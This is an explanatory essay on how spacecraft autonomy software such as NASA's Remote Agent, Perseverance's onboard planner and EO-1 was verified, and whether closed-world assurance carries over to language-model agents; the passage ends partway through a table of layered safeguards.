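# Closed-World Verification of Spacecraft Autonomy and the Assurance of Language-Model Agents

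## What verification assumes about the world

A spacecraft far from Earth sometimes has to act before anyone on the ground can respond, so engineers check its software before launch. They check it against a bounded description of the world: a fixed list of commands, a physical model of the surroundings, written requirements and a limited set of plans. Language-model agents are newer programs that also act without step-by-step control, taking instructions in ordinary language and carrying them out by sending email, running code or operating other software. Developers do not ordinarily write a bounded description of the world for an agent that answers email, and specialists disagree about whether anyone can be as confident in such an agent before release as in spacecraft software before launch.

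### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that the specification and the resulting system serve the real need. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur's survey from the agency's Ames Research Center, summarizes verification as "does things right" and validation as "does the right things". A thermostat that holds a cabin at exactly the specified temperature passes verification, but it fails validation if the specified temperature is wrong.

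Both checks matter more when nobody can supervise the system as it runs. Pecheur, writing soon after 1999, described missions in which a full team of engineers watched each spacecraft from the ground and decided how to respond to unforeseen events. Engineers cannot step in quickly when the spacecraft is far away. A signal takes up to 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so as many as 40 minutes can pass between a fault and the arrival of a correction, even if the operators decide at once. No signal gets through while the craft is behind a planet. Such a mission needs up-front assurance, meaning justified confidence, gained before deployment, that the system will stay within stated limits without live supervision.

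Testing gives only partial assurance. The number of event combinations an autonomous controller may encounter grows exponentially with the size of the system, and a test suite covers a very small portion of them. A passed test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several parts of the controller run at the same time, and the same inputs can produce different behaviour if those parts run in a different order.

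Model checking is one way around both difficulties. Engineers describe the program as a set of states and the allowed moves between them. A tool then follows every move from the initial states until it has visited every reachable state. If one of those states breaks a stated rule, the tool prints the path that led there. The search is exhaustive, but it covers only the description, which may leave things out. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, note that engineers often have to verify a model of a complex system instead of the system itself, and that nobody can model an aspect of the environment that nobody knows about. The tool will miss any violation that depends on a move missing from the description.

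### Two senses of "closed world"

Logicians have a precise version of this habit of treating whatever is missing as impossible. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) considers how a computer should answer questions from a store of facts. Suppose an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects, and has no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. Ordinary logic leaves open whether the flight connects them, because no entry rules it out. A traveller would conclude that it does not. Reiter's closed-world assumption makes the traveller's inference a rule by treating any basic positive statement as false if it cannot be proved from the database.

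The rule saves a great deal of writing, since false statements usually far outnumber true ones. It also "presumes total knowledge about the domain", as Reiter put it, and he showed that it can produce contradictions without that knowledge. In an example adapted from his, a database's only entry is that valve A or valve B is open. Neither valve can be proved open from that entry, so under the rule both are closed, which contradicts the entry.

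In engineering, the closed-world assumption has a wider sense: everything relevant to safety appears in the verifier's model, and nothing outside the model will happen. This is the sense that matters when comparing spacecraft with language-model agents. Like Reiter's rule, it treats whatever is absent as false, but often with weaker justification. An airline's timetable is complete because the airline decides which flights to run. Spacecraft engineers' list of commands is complete for the same reason, since they wrote it. But they do not control radiation, dust or the ageing of a switch, so for these the assumption is a claim about the physical world that may be false.

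### Knowledge, specification and requirement

Software acts on the world through a few switches and observes it through a few sensors, but the people who commission it care about events further off, such as whether a lift reaches the right floor. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson connect the two using three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the paper, defines. A requirement, R, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine; Zave later wrote that where requirements are concerned the environment is "the only thing". Domain knowledge, K, describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, S, is a desired property that programmers can implement directly.

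In the notation of *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), the three must stand in the relation

K, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, where others write K, and insists that the deduction must go through "with no further knowledge of the environment". Whatever the argument relies on has to be on the page. K and S must also be consistent with each other, a condition that *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) spells out. Without it the scheme would be worthless, because any conclusion at all follows from a contradiction.

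Take an invented spacecraft with a heater and a camera on one power supply. If the load goes above what the supply can deliver, a breaker opens and everything loses power, including the computer. R is that the load never exceeds what the supply can deliver. The software cannot set the load directly. It can only send four commands: heater on, heater off, camera on, camera off. S is therefore a rule about commands. The software begins by sending "off" to both units, and afterwards it never sends "on" to one of them unless its latest command to the other was "off". K contains what the engineers take to be true of the hardware:

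- The supply can deliver 100 watts.
- The computer and the radio together draw a constant 40 watts.
- The heater draws 30 watts when it is on, and the camera 45. Neither draws anything when it is off.
- A unit is on only if the latest command to it was "on".
- Nothing else draws power from the supply.

S implies that at most one unit at any moment has "on" as its latest command. K implies that a unit can be on only if its latest command is "on", so the heater and the camera are never on together. The three possible states are both off, only the heater on, and only the camera on, with loads of 40, 70 and 85 watts, all below 100. A model checker would reach the same result by visiting these three states and finding no violation.

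Suppose the heater's switch sticks closed after some months in flight. The software sends "heater off" and then "camera on", as S allows. The heater keeps drawing its 30 watts, the camera adds 45, and the load reaches 115 watts. The breaker opens and the computer loses power. No programmer made a mistake, and the proof is still valid, because R does follow from K and S. The spacecraft fails because K is false, since a unit was on although the latest command to it was "off". K could also fail with every switch working. If dust on the solar panels cut the supply to 80 watts, turning on the camera would open the breaker even with the heater off.

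The statement that nothing else draws power is the hardest part of K to support. Engineers can measure what a heater draws, and they can measure the total current on the ground to check that nothing else is drawing power that day. But the statement has to hold for the whole flight, even under faults that nobody has thought of. It is a small example of the closed-world assumption, and a less careful team might never have written it down.

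The engineers could repair the design by fitting a current sensor to the heater and changing S so that the camera comes on only when the sensor reads zero. The proof would then depend on the sensor instead of the heater's switch. The programmers could not have made this repair alone, because the software could not detect the stuck switch without the sensor. Jackson gives a similar case, in which a customer wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this with conventional lift equipment, because the equipment cannot identify which passenger has left.

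Some verification work keeps the dependence on K in plain view. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) concerns, among other things, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013)

One example is a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person. Model checking the program alone showed that the robot either records a sighting or visits every square. To prove that the robot and the person end up in the same square, the verifiers had to add explicit assumptions that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work.

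Outside such work, the assumptions often go unstated. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, discusses a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The cause may have been an implicit premise in the braking logic, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. A plane skimming over standing water can move without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each doubtful assumption and searching for conditions that would make the negation true. He applies this to an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the premise that a faster engine means the driver wants to start. He finds that the air conditioner also speeds up the engine on a hot day.

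Such a search can only draw on what engineers already know about the domain, and Jackson explains why that knowledge may be incomplete. Manufacturers build computers to behave as the manual describes, so a programmer can treat the machine as a formal system. The rest of the world was not built to fit a description, and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Verification means proving that the domain knowledge K and the specification S entail the requirements R, and that the program meets S. Checking whether K is true takes measurement, study and advice from people who know the domain, which is closer to validation. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies this point to machine-learning systems and adds that domain assumptions can become false over time.

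### Four conditions

The proof about the heater and the camera was easy partly because the invented spacecraft has *bounded commands*, a *modelled environment* and *explicit requirements*. The software can send only four commands, so S can cover them all. K models the environment, and the requirement is a limit in watts that a program can check. Leahy and colleagues call precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite to verification, and say that the "reasonable" conduct people expect of a human decision-maker is very difficult to put in that form.

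The remaining condition is that the *plan space*, the set of all plans the system can produce, is finite. A finite plan space can still be very large. With four commands there are 1,048,576 sequences of ten commands and more than a trillion sequences of twenty. A model checker can handle this because many sequences lead to the same state, but the number of states also grows quickly. Thirty independent on/off units have over a billion combinations. Pecheur estimated that the tools of his day could handle several million states, and he found that most of the work went into turning a program into a model small enough to search. Theorem provers, which specialists use to build a proof by logical induction, can deal with unbounded systems, but Pecheur judged that they took so much skill and effort that they suited only small designs. A finite plan space is therefore necessary for automatic, exhaustive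 checking, but not always for proof in general.

### An onboard planner and a language-model agent

An onboard planner is a program that schedules activities to reach the goals it is given. Engineers supply it with a domain model, which lists the activities the spacecraft can perform, the resources each one uses and the constraints among them. For the invented spacecraft, the domain model would contain a heating activity, an imaging activity and the constraint that the two may not overlap. Given the goal of taking a picture at noon with a warm camera, the planner searches for a schedule that satisfies every constraint. It might schedule an hour of heating that ends before noon, and then the picture. A separate program, the executive, sends the commands. The Remote Agent, which NASA flew on its Deep Space One probe in 1999, worked roughly this way. Because such a system makes its own plans,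 it can build sequences of actions for situations that nobody anticipated at design time, but every sequence still consists of activities from the domain model, under constraints that engineers wrote.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop. The model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and then to follow instructions and give answers that the developers want. A surrounding program gives the model a text containing the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model produces more text. That text can include a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as sending an email or executing code. The surrounding program runs the function, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue until it produces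 a final answer. An agent asked to move Thursday's meetings and tell everyone may read the calendar, change three entries and write three emails. The calendar entries reach the model as text alongside the request, and anyone who can send the user an invitation can put words in them. The list of tools may be short, but a single tool can accept any email or any piece of code, and no engineer has written out which activities are possible and what each one does. Those who doubt that anyone can assure such agents in advance argue that, because of these features, the agents fail the four conditions.

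## The view that a closed world made spacecraft autonomy verifiable

One explanation for the success of spacecraft verification is that engineers could list in advance everything their software would have to handle. Commands, surroundings, requirements and plans all had limits, so a team could choose tests that covered them and write a program to check the results. The best evidence for this view comes from NASA's Remote Agent, a planner that controlled the Deep Space One probe for parts of one week in May 1999, and from the onboard planner that has scheduled the Perseverance rover's days on Mars since October 2023.

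### A planner with eleven activities

The Remote Agent's three main parts were a planner, an executive, and Livingstone, a program that worked out which hardware had failed. The spacecraft acted on plans without approval from the ground. At the start of the experiment, and after any failure it could not repair, the executive put the spacecraft into an idle state that was safe to hold indefinitely. The planner then had a set time, typically one to four hours, to return a plan.

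Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, distinguish two kinds of planner failure. The planner may find no plan before its time runs out, or it may return a plan that breaks a requirement. Their argument for ruling out bad plans has much the same form as K, S ⊢ R. If the domain model entails the requirements, and the planner always enforces the domain model, then every plan meets the requirements. Proving the entailment would have been ideal, but they judged the problem almost certainly undecidable in general (no algorithm can solve it for every possible model), so they tested the planner instead.

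Bounded commands made the testing manageable. The domain model contained 11 activities, and the planner could not add more. These activities covered running the ion engine, using the camera, turning the spacecraft and setting off simulated faults, since real ones were unlikely during so short an experiment. The model also defined eight types of goal. An image goal, for example, specified a target, a number of exposures up to 20 and an exposure length on a scale from 0 to 15.

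The engineers modelled the hardware in a similar way. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the modes that Livingstone recognised. Each of 12 power switches could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or unknown. Livingstone's model therefore included a stuck switch, the failure that cut power to the invented spacecraft in the previous section because its engineers had no entry for it. The team deliberately gave the three power buses, which distribute electricity, no failure mode because it considered such a failure too unlikely and too fatal to be worth diagnosing.

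### Choosing the tests

Smith and colleagues described each planning problem with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the direction the spacecraft was pointing, the length of a turn and the number of images per target. Some parameters had only two or three possible values. For those with a wide or infinite range, a test engineer picked a few values, either where the planner's behaviour seemed likely to change or simply a high, a middle and a low one. These values can be combined in about 30 billion ways.

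Nobody could run that many tests, so the team used a method from conventional software testing called all-pairs selection. It chooses tests so that, for any two parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. For example, three on/off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests are enough: one with all three switches off, and the three with exactly two on. These tests cover all four on/off combinations of any two switches.

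Testing pairs saves more tests as the number of parameters grows, because each test covers one pair of values for every possible pair of parameters. For the Remote Agent's 20 parameters, 126 tests covered every pair of values that the mission's operating rules allowed. Those rules excluded some combinations, such as thrusting with the ion engine in a plan for the 12-hour version of the experiment.

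Smith and colleagues also calculated how many tests they would need for a much wider range of goals, with up to three goals of every type and freely chosen times and arguments. This would take 140 parameters. With three values for each, there are 3¹⁴⁰ combinations, or about 6 × 10⁶⁶, but 175 tests would cover every pair of values for any two parameters. So few tests are enough because each one covers a pair of values for all 9,730 pairs of parameters at once, and there are only 87,570 pairs of values to cover, nine for each pair of parameters. With five values for each parameter, the number of tests rises only to 337.

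The team never ran this larger set, but the calculation is the strongest arithmetic in favour of the view. Even an enormous space of plans or inputs can be tested systematically if someone can list the parameters and their values, and here the list exists because engineers wrote the domain model.

When an all-pairs test failed, it was hard to tell which difference mattered, because the test differed from the standard case in many ways at once. The team therefore added an all-values set, in which each test changed one parameter from a baseline that already produced a valid plan, so the changed value was responsible for any failure.

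### A program that judges plans

Reading hundreds of plans by hand would have been impractical, so the team wrote a test oracle, a program that checks results automatically. It loaded each plan into a database and checked it against requirements in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "every" and "some". A simpler oracle checked whether the planner had finished in time.

Suppose the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it. In logical form, every imaging activity in the plan must have an entry that points the spacecraft at the same target and lasts at least as long as the imaging. A program can search the plan for imaging activities that lack such an entry, without having to judge whether the plan is sensible.

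Smith and colleagues saw little point in checking plans against the domain model alone, since a plan can satisfy every constraint in a faulty model. They wrote a separate, small set of requirements and had spacecraft engineers review English versions of them. Because the requirements were explicit, an oracle could check plans against them automatically, which could expose errors in the domain model. The oracle also checked plans against the model's own constraints, which could expose errors in the planning program. Smith and colleagues conceded that the requirements might be incomplete, or that the English might not match the logic.

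Running and analysing 289 cases took about six work-weeks, of which the computer time for running the cases and the oracles was only a tenth of a week. Updating and debugging the tests and tools took three weeks, largely because other developers kept changing the planner's inputs and interfaces. Reviewing the oracles' output took another week and a half. The oracles could detect that a plan had failed a requirement, but a person had to find out why.

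The all-pairs and all-values tests together found 88% of the known bugs that produced wrong plans or no plan, but only half of the known bugs in the planner's interfaces and search program. These percentages count only bugs that were eventually discovered, so the true figures could be lower. Of the 129 bugs the two sets found, the all-values tests alone found 104. This suggests that a single unusual value was enough to trigger most of the planner's defects, which would explain why testing small combinations worked well.

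The planner showed no faults in flight. Smith and colleagues do not treat this as a measurement of reliability, and write that they have no objective measurement of it. The experiment lasted a few days, and the planner produced only a handful of plans.

### Turns longer than twenty minutes

The tests depended on a model of the environment, and part of that model was wrong. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the planner's tests assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, while real turns could take more than an hour. A long turn leaves less time for everything else and makes a plan harder to find.

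The mission also changed while the tests were under way. In March 1999 Deep Space One's managers ruled out switching the camera off, because they worried about its temperature, and limited the engine to about 12 hours of thrust. The Remote Agent team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. The six-day schedule had idle time between activities, so the planner could usually add an activity without disturbing the others. The two-day schedule had little idle time, so the planner had to backtrack, undoing earlier choices and trying again, and sometimes it ran out of time before it finished.

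All-pairs selection could also miss bugs that required a particular combination of three values. One bug depended on the exact values of the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next period reserved for navigation images, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Tests that cover every pair of values may never include all three together, just as none of the four tests in the three-switch example has all three switches on. Smith and colleagues say the team found the bug by luck while integrating the software.

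After the formal testing of 1998, the team filed 22 more change requests for the planner, just over 9% of all problem reports about it. In most of these cases the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time. The team had too little time to redo the whole test suite, so it concentrated on the most important variable, which was when the planner might have to make a new plan.

The planner might have to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The engineers went through the domain model by hand and identified 25 times at which the structure of the resulting plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near and between these times. The tests exposed two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team prepared a procedure for that case.

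A supporter of the closed-world view can take this episode as confirmation. Each problem came from a range that was too narrow, an untried value or a change in the mission, and the engineers could respond because they had a domain model to analyse. They could work out the 25 times only because the model included the dependencies between activities. An objector can reply that the team learned of the longer turns just before flight, and that no calculation inside the model could have revealed them. Both are right, although the objection concerns K, which verification takes as given.

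The team also dealt with known bugs by avoiding them. Every repair changed software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. A board of senior project members reviewed 66 proposed changes and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to leave a bug in place and choose a scenario and inputs that would not trigger it, which a team can do only if it controls the inputs.

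During the flight, the planner's search took a different path from the one the engineers had seen on the ground, and at first they could not explain why. They later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues argue that although nobody had tried that combination of pictures, the tests had covered how the planner achieved each individual picture, and that confidence in the parts can build confidence in the whole. Their argument requires the new problem to consist of the same parts as the old ones, which a fixed domain model ensures. They also admit that they had no method for characterising the Remote Agent's behaviour in novel situations, which made it hard to state exactly where the guarantee ended.

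### Model checking the executive

The executive posed a different problem from the planner because it ran many tasks at once, and a test exercises only one of the orders in which they can run. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker SPIN in April and May 1997 to examine every order in a simplified version of the code.

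They concentrated on the part of the executive that stops tasks from interfering with each other, as when one task needs the camera on and another tries to turn it off. A task has to lock a property, such as "camera on", in a shared table before making it true. A separate database records which properties hold on the spacecraft. If a locked property stops holding, perhaps because a device has failed, a background program called the daemon should detect the mismatch and interrupt the tasks that rely on that property.

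The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code in the programming language LISP to a model of 500 lines, with a limited number of tasks and properties. They checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If the database and a locked entry in the table disagree, every task that relies on the lock stops, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it.

SPIN searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took between half a second and 20 seconds. The work turned up five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and one only made the program run some code twice. The lock error arose because the daemon could interrupt a task that was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The Remote Agent's programmers said that they would probably not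 have found these errors otherwise.

All four conditions hold in this small model. It has a fixed set of operations, two explicit requirements and a finite number of states. Its environment is also very simple, since a property can break at any moment. Engineers therefore only have to list what can change, which is much easier than predicting when it will.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks over six weeks, while checking it took about one week. The group simplified the code by judgement and did not prove that the simplified version kept all the original errors, so finding no errors in the model would not have shown that the LISP program had none. However, every error that SPIN found in the model was also in the program.

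### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on the morning of 17 May 1999, California time. It planned, took pictures, responded to a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning the team noticed that it had not switched the engine off as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan because two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other.

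Each task worked in a loop. It kept a note of how many times a certain event had occurred, and compared the note with the current count. If the numbers were the same, nothing new had happened and the task would wait for the next signal. If they differed, it carried on at once. Call the tasks A and B, and suppose that A waits for event 1, which B signals, and B waits for event 2, which A signals. The failure then takes five steps:

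1. A compares its note with the count for event 1. They match, so A is about to wait.
2. Before A starts waiting, the computer switches to B.
3. B signals event 1. The count goes up, and the signal wakes any task that is waiting for the event. A is not waiting yet, so the signal has no effect on it.
4. B goes on to wait for event 2.
5. The computer switches back to A, which has already made its comparison. A starts to wait for event 1.

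A will not signal event 2 until event 1 happens again, and B will not signal event 1 until event 2 happens. The fix is to put the comparison and the start of the wait into a critical section, which is code that runs without interruption. B's signal then arrives either before the comparison, so the comparison uses the new count, or after A has started waiting, so the signal wakes it.

This failure had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The time between comparing and waiting is very short, and testers could not control when the computer switched tasks. Nayak and colleagues write that the race between the two tasks had occurred thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock.

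In 1997, two years earlier, SPIN had found the same mistake in the daemon. The daemon also compared counts and then went to sleep, and if a property broke between those two steps, the daemon missed the warning. The group recommended a critical section for that code. Nobody checked the code that failed in flight, because programmers wrote it after the study had ended. The study was meant to evaluate the technique, and the group had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive.

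After the failure, the Ames group tested whether it could find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code on a Friday and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others spent the weekend turning part of the code into a small model, and by Sunday a model checker had found the deadlock. But the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997, so the tool in effect confirmed a suspicion. The 1997 result is better evidence because the tool found that error before anyone suspected it.

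This history is the clearest case for the closed-world view. The deadlock arose entirely within the software, not from any unknown feature of space. A model checker could have searched the finite set of task orders that contained it, and the team had a tool that caught this exact kind of error. Bernard and colleagues, who had concentrated on testing the domain models, similarly concluded that engineers should also use formal methods on the underlying general-purpose programs. Those programs stay the same from one mission to the next, so missions can share the cost of verifying them.

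The team designed a six-hour scenario overnight to cover the remaining 30% or so of the objectives. Managers accepted the scenario but declined to send up the repaired code, because they thought it had been tested too little and a second deadlock was very unlikely. Friday's run met the remaining objectives, but a message about the state of the ion engine was lost on its way to the Remote Agent, so the agent's record of the engine no longer matched its real state. The team had known that lost messages could cause this and had placed the problem outside the scope of the experiment. The mismatch did no harm, but it came from an event outside the model.

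### Perseverance's planner

Perseverance's onboard planner runs a flagship mission from day to day, and its designers gave it less freedom than the Remote Agent, an experiment that flew for less than a week. Before October 2023, operators sent the rover a timetable that fixed when each activity would start and when the rover would sleep. They could not predict temperatures or durations exactly, so they left generous margins. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study of the earlier Curiosity rover in which activities under-ran their allocated time by 28% on average.

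Operators now send a list of activities, each with a priority, a range of permitted times and any conditions that link it to other activities. The planner decides when each one happens, and it adds the heating, waking and sleeping that the activities require. It can delay an activity or leave it out, but it cannot invent one. (The language model that planned drives for Perseverance in December 2025, which JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes, is a separate system.)

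The planner schedules greedily. It takes activities in order of priority, places each at a time that satisfies all the constraints, and never changes an earlier choice. Suppose an imaging activity can happen at ten or at two, and a lower-priority drive only at ten. If the planner puts the imaging at ten, it will leave out the drive, although a planner that searched further would have fitted in both.

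In exchange, the rover gets a planner that always finishes. The Remote Agent's late problems had mostly been searches that ran out of time, and a planner that never backtracks cannot fail in that way. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains that the developers established this by showing that the number of steps in each part of the method is limited by the size of its input. They also replaced a calculation that estimated heating times by repeated approximation with a look-up table. The rover's processor is also slow and must share its time with other critical software. The developers worked out a more efficient way to reschedule but left it out, partly because it would have added verification work.

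### From an unbounded problem to 32 sets of tests

Testing was still difficult. The schedule changes with the temperature, the battery and the time each activity takes, and the planner revises it about every hour while the rover is awake and after any significant surprise. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, call this an "unbounded problem space" that the team had to divide into a finite number of tests. Teams had mostly tested earlier planners, such as the one on the satellite EO-1, by running whole scenarios with varied values. Reich and Chien judged this would not be enough for a rover, whose surroundings and activities are less predictable.

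The team started with what the planner had to be able to do, which included managing power and energy, respecting the links between activities, handling heating, wake-ups and shutdowns, and working with the rover's fault protection. It turned the planner's goals into requirements and grouped their tests into "verification activities." For the first release, 32 such activities covered 154 requirements, and a table recorded which tests provided evidence for each requirement.

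The requirements are precise enough to settle unusual cases. One covers an activity whose condition refers to another activity, X, that is in neither the current plan nor the last two. The software must treat the condition as false even if it is negated. "X has not been scheduled" is then false when X does not exist, whereas under Reiter's rule it would be true. An engineer can check that the software follows the chosen convention, though either could be defended. The team wrote a test with an activity that could run if A had succeeded or if the non-existent X had not been scheduled, and then made A fail.

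In another test, activity C required A to succeed and B to finish, while D and E each needed only the activity before it to have finished or to be absent from the schedule. When the tester sent a command that made A fail, C disappeared from the schedule, as it should, and D and E still ran. The team chose this arrangement because the engineers who drive the rover intended to use it and it keeps one failure from cancelling everything that follows.

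The greedy method also made outcomes easier to predict. The planner considers only a limited number of activities at a time, and in one test the limit was ten from a list of twenty. The permitted time for one of the ten highest-priority activities had already passed, so it should not have counted towards the limit. The eleventh activity should therefore have appeared in the first schedule, and it did. A tester could work out the right answer before running the software, which is harder with a planner that searches among many possible schedules.

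The team ran most of the tests in software that simulated the rover several times faster than real time. They used a testbed with real flight computers when timing or heating required it, and a nearly identical rover on Earth for complete rehearsals. Perseverance had landed in February 2021 and operated for roughly 500 Martian days, or sols, before the test campaign, so the team based the environment model on data from Mars. Engineers could convert plans that the rover had already carried out into plans for the new software, using recorded temperatures, battery levels and durations. This real data replaced a planned programme of Monte Carlo testing, in which a computer runs many cases with random values. Reich and Chien note that this programme would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

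Testing found 57 anomalies. The engineers resolved some by changing the software and others by giving operators rules to follow, much as the Remote Agent's board had avoided bugs by restricting inputs. Several of the most serious anomalies involved heating, where the planner depends on physical conditions that are hard to know. For example, if a heater stops early, nobody can be sure how far the heat has spread through the mechanism. Before regular use, the team also tested the planner in three short trials on the rover between May and July 2023.

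### Two years on Mars

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien. It had run its scheduler 10,688 times and executed 11,864 activities that operators had requested. Operators had gone back to the old timetables only while the Sun lay between Earth and Mars and interrupted communication. Chien reports very few anomalies in flight.

This record is much longer than the Remote Agent's, and it is what one would expect if the tests had covered the conditions that matter. But it comes from the laboratory that built the planner, and a record of no forced returns to the old method is weaker evidence than a record of no failures. If every sol were an independent trial with the same risk, 656 sols without a forced return would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 220 sols. Each plan also covered only 1.7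 sols on average, so people on Earth chose the activities again about every two days.

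## The view that spacecraft assurance never rested on a complete model

Operators on Earth still choose Perseverance's activities, and they can go back to the old timetables if the planner malfunctions. Skeptics of the closed-world explanation attribute safety mostly to arrangements like these. They argue that the verifier's model always left things out, that engineers knew this, and that spacecraft survived because of generous margins, several layers of checks, safe mode and repairs from the ground.

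The history of flight software supports part of this view. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reviews seven NASA software projects, from the Remote Agent to Perseverance's planner, which was then still in testing. It distinguishes testing, formal methods, which try to prove properties of a program by analysis or search, and informal methods such as design reviews, code reviews and safety analysis, which depend on experts reading and arguing. Testing and informal methods took most of the effort in every project. The formal methods were static analysers, which scan source code for known kinds of mistake without running it, with a few exceptions such as the model checking of critical code for the Curiosity rover.

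Chien gives four reasons:

- Someone has to write formal descriptions of the planner's model, its algorithm and the property to prove. This takes a great deal of work, and the descriptions may themselves be wrong, so they need checking too.
- Spacecraft problems mix geometry, continuous quantities and clocks of different resolution, which formal tools handle badly.
- A complete search is often too large to finish, and a partial one can find errors but cannot show that there are none.
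- The work takes rare expertise. World-class specialists did the model checking for Curiosity.

Testing leaves bugs behind as well. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code for the space shuttle's highly verified software, and 1.4 in a broader survey. At those rates, Perseverance's planner, which has about 56,000 lines, would have about 6 or 78 remaining defects. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from other software.

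Chien remains optimistic about formal methods because he expects testing and human review to become unworkable as autonomous systems grow. Feather and Pinto, software assurance researchers at JPL, wrote in *Assurance for Autonomy* (2023) that assurance practices have been refined over decades of spaceflight, but that there is relatively little experience of applying them to autonomy. Feather had also worked on a planner for a CubeSat (a type of small satellite) that was already in orbit. The team organised its evidence for the planner as an assurance case, also called a safety case. According to the summary on CPS-VO, an online research library, the satellite's manageable size made the attempt plausible.

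### How safe mode shortens the proof

The invented spacecraft from the first section shows what margins and safe mode contribute. Its heater and camera shared a 100-watt supply, and the design failed when the heater's switch stuck closed and the load reached 115 watts. A 120-watt supply would have made the same fault harmless. K would still have been false, since the heater would have stayed on after a command to turn it off. A margin lets the spacecraft survive errors in K, including unforeseen ones, if they are small enough.

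Safe mode can handle larger errors. Suppose the heater and the camera get their power through a relay that opens when the supply voltage sags, which happens whenever the load exceeds what the supply can deliver. The relay cuts both units off, and the computer and radio keep running on 40 watts while they wait for instructions. The stuck switch would open the relay, and so would dust that cut the supply to 80 watts while the camera was on and the load was 85. The engineers need not have predicted either cause, because the relay responds to the voltage drop.

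This design still has a proof, but K is much shorter. Its assumptions are that the relay opens in time, that the supply can always deliver 40 watts, and that only the computer and the radio draw power ahead of the relay. The requirement R is also weaker, because it now covers only power for the computer and radio. The team has one argument for survival, which depends on a few facts about the hardware, and another for taking pictures, which depends on everything in the original K.

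Operators on the ground then deal with the longer list. If they see that the supply has fallen to 80 watts, they can send a new rule that keeps the camera off until the dust clears, in effect rewriting K and S during the mission. This works only if the spacecraft survives long enough for them to diagnose the problem.

A spacecraft in open space usually has a good fallback state, in which it turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off what it does not need and waits. Choosing a fallback state can be harder for other vehicles. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects a vehicle slowing too gradually when it brakes. Detecting the fault does not determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

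### Four places to stop a bad command

NASA's satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), launched in November 2000, shows how these protections worked together. In January 2004 it began using onboard software that examined its pictures for lava, floods or cloud and planned new pictures in response. The software became the satellite's primary system for planning and controlling operations and stayed in use until 2017. EO-1 had only about five contacts with the ground a day, each ten minutes long.

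Cichy, Chien and colleagues describe three layers of onboard software in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*. A planner chose activities over tens of minutes. An executive expanded them into detailed commands, reacting within seconds. The satellite's existing flight software ran below both and could not distinguish the executive's commands from those sent by people on the ground, so its protections applied equally to both. It rejected dangerous commands and put the satellite into safe mode if it detected a hazardous state. Operators could also disconnect the new software through the single interface that carried its commands.

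Specialists in each subsystem studied the commands that the new software could issue and listed more than 80 ways they might harm the satellite. The team then put safeguards against each hazard into as many layers as it could. Cichy and colleagues give two examples.

| Layer | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Sunlight enters an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command within the time limit | Check which way the satellite points while the covers are open |
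| Planner | Build each activity with both commands, within the time limit | Schedule turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Time the instrument and send "off" if it stays on too long | Refuse to start a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and the satellite points near the Sun |

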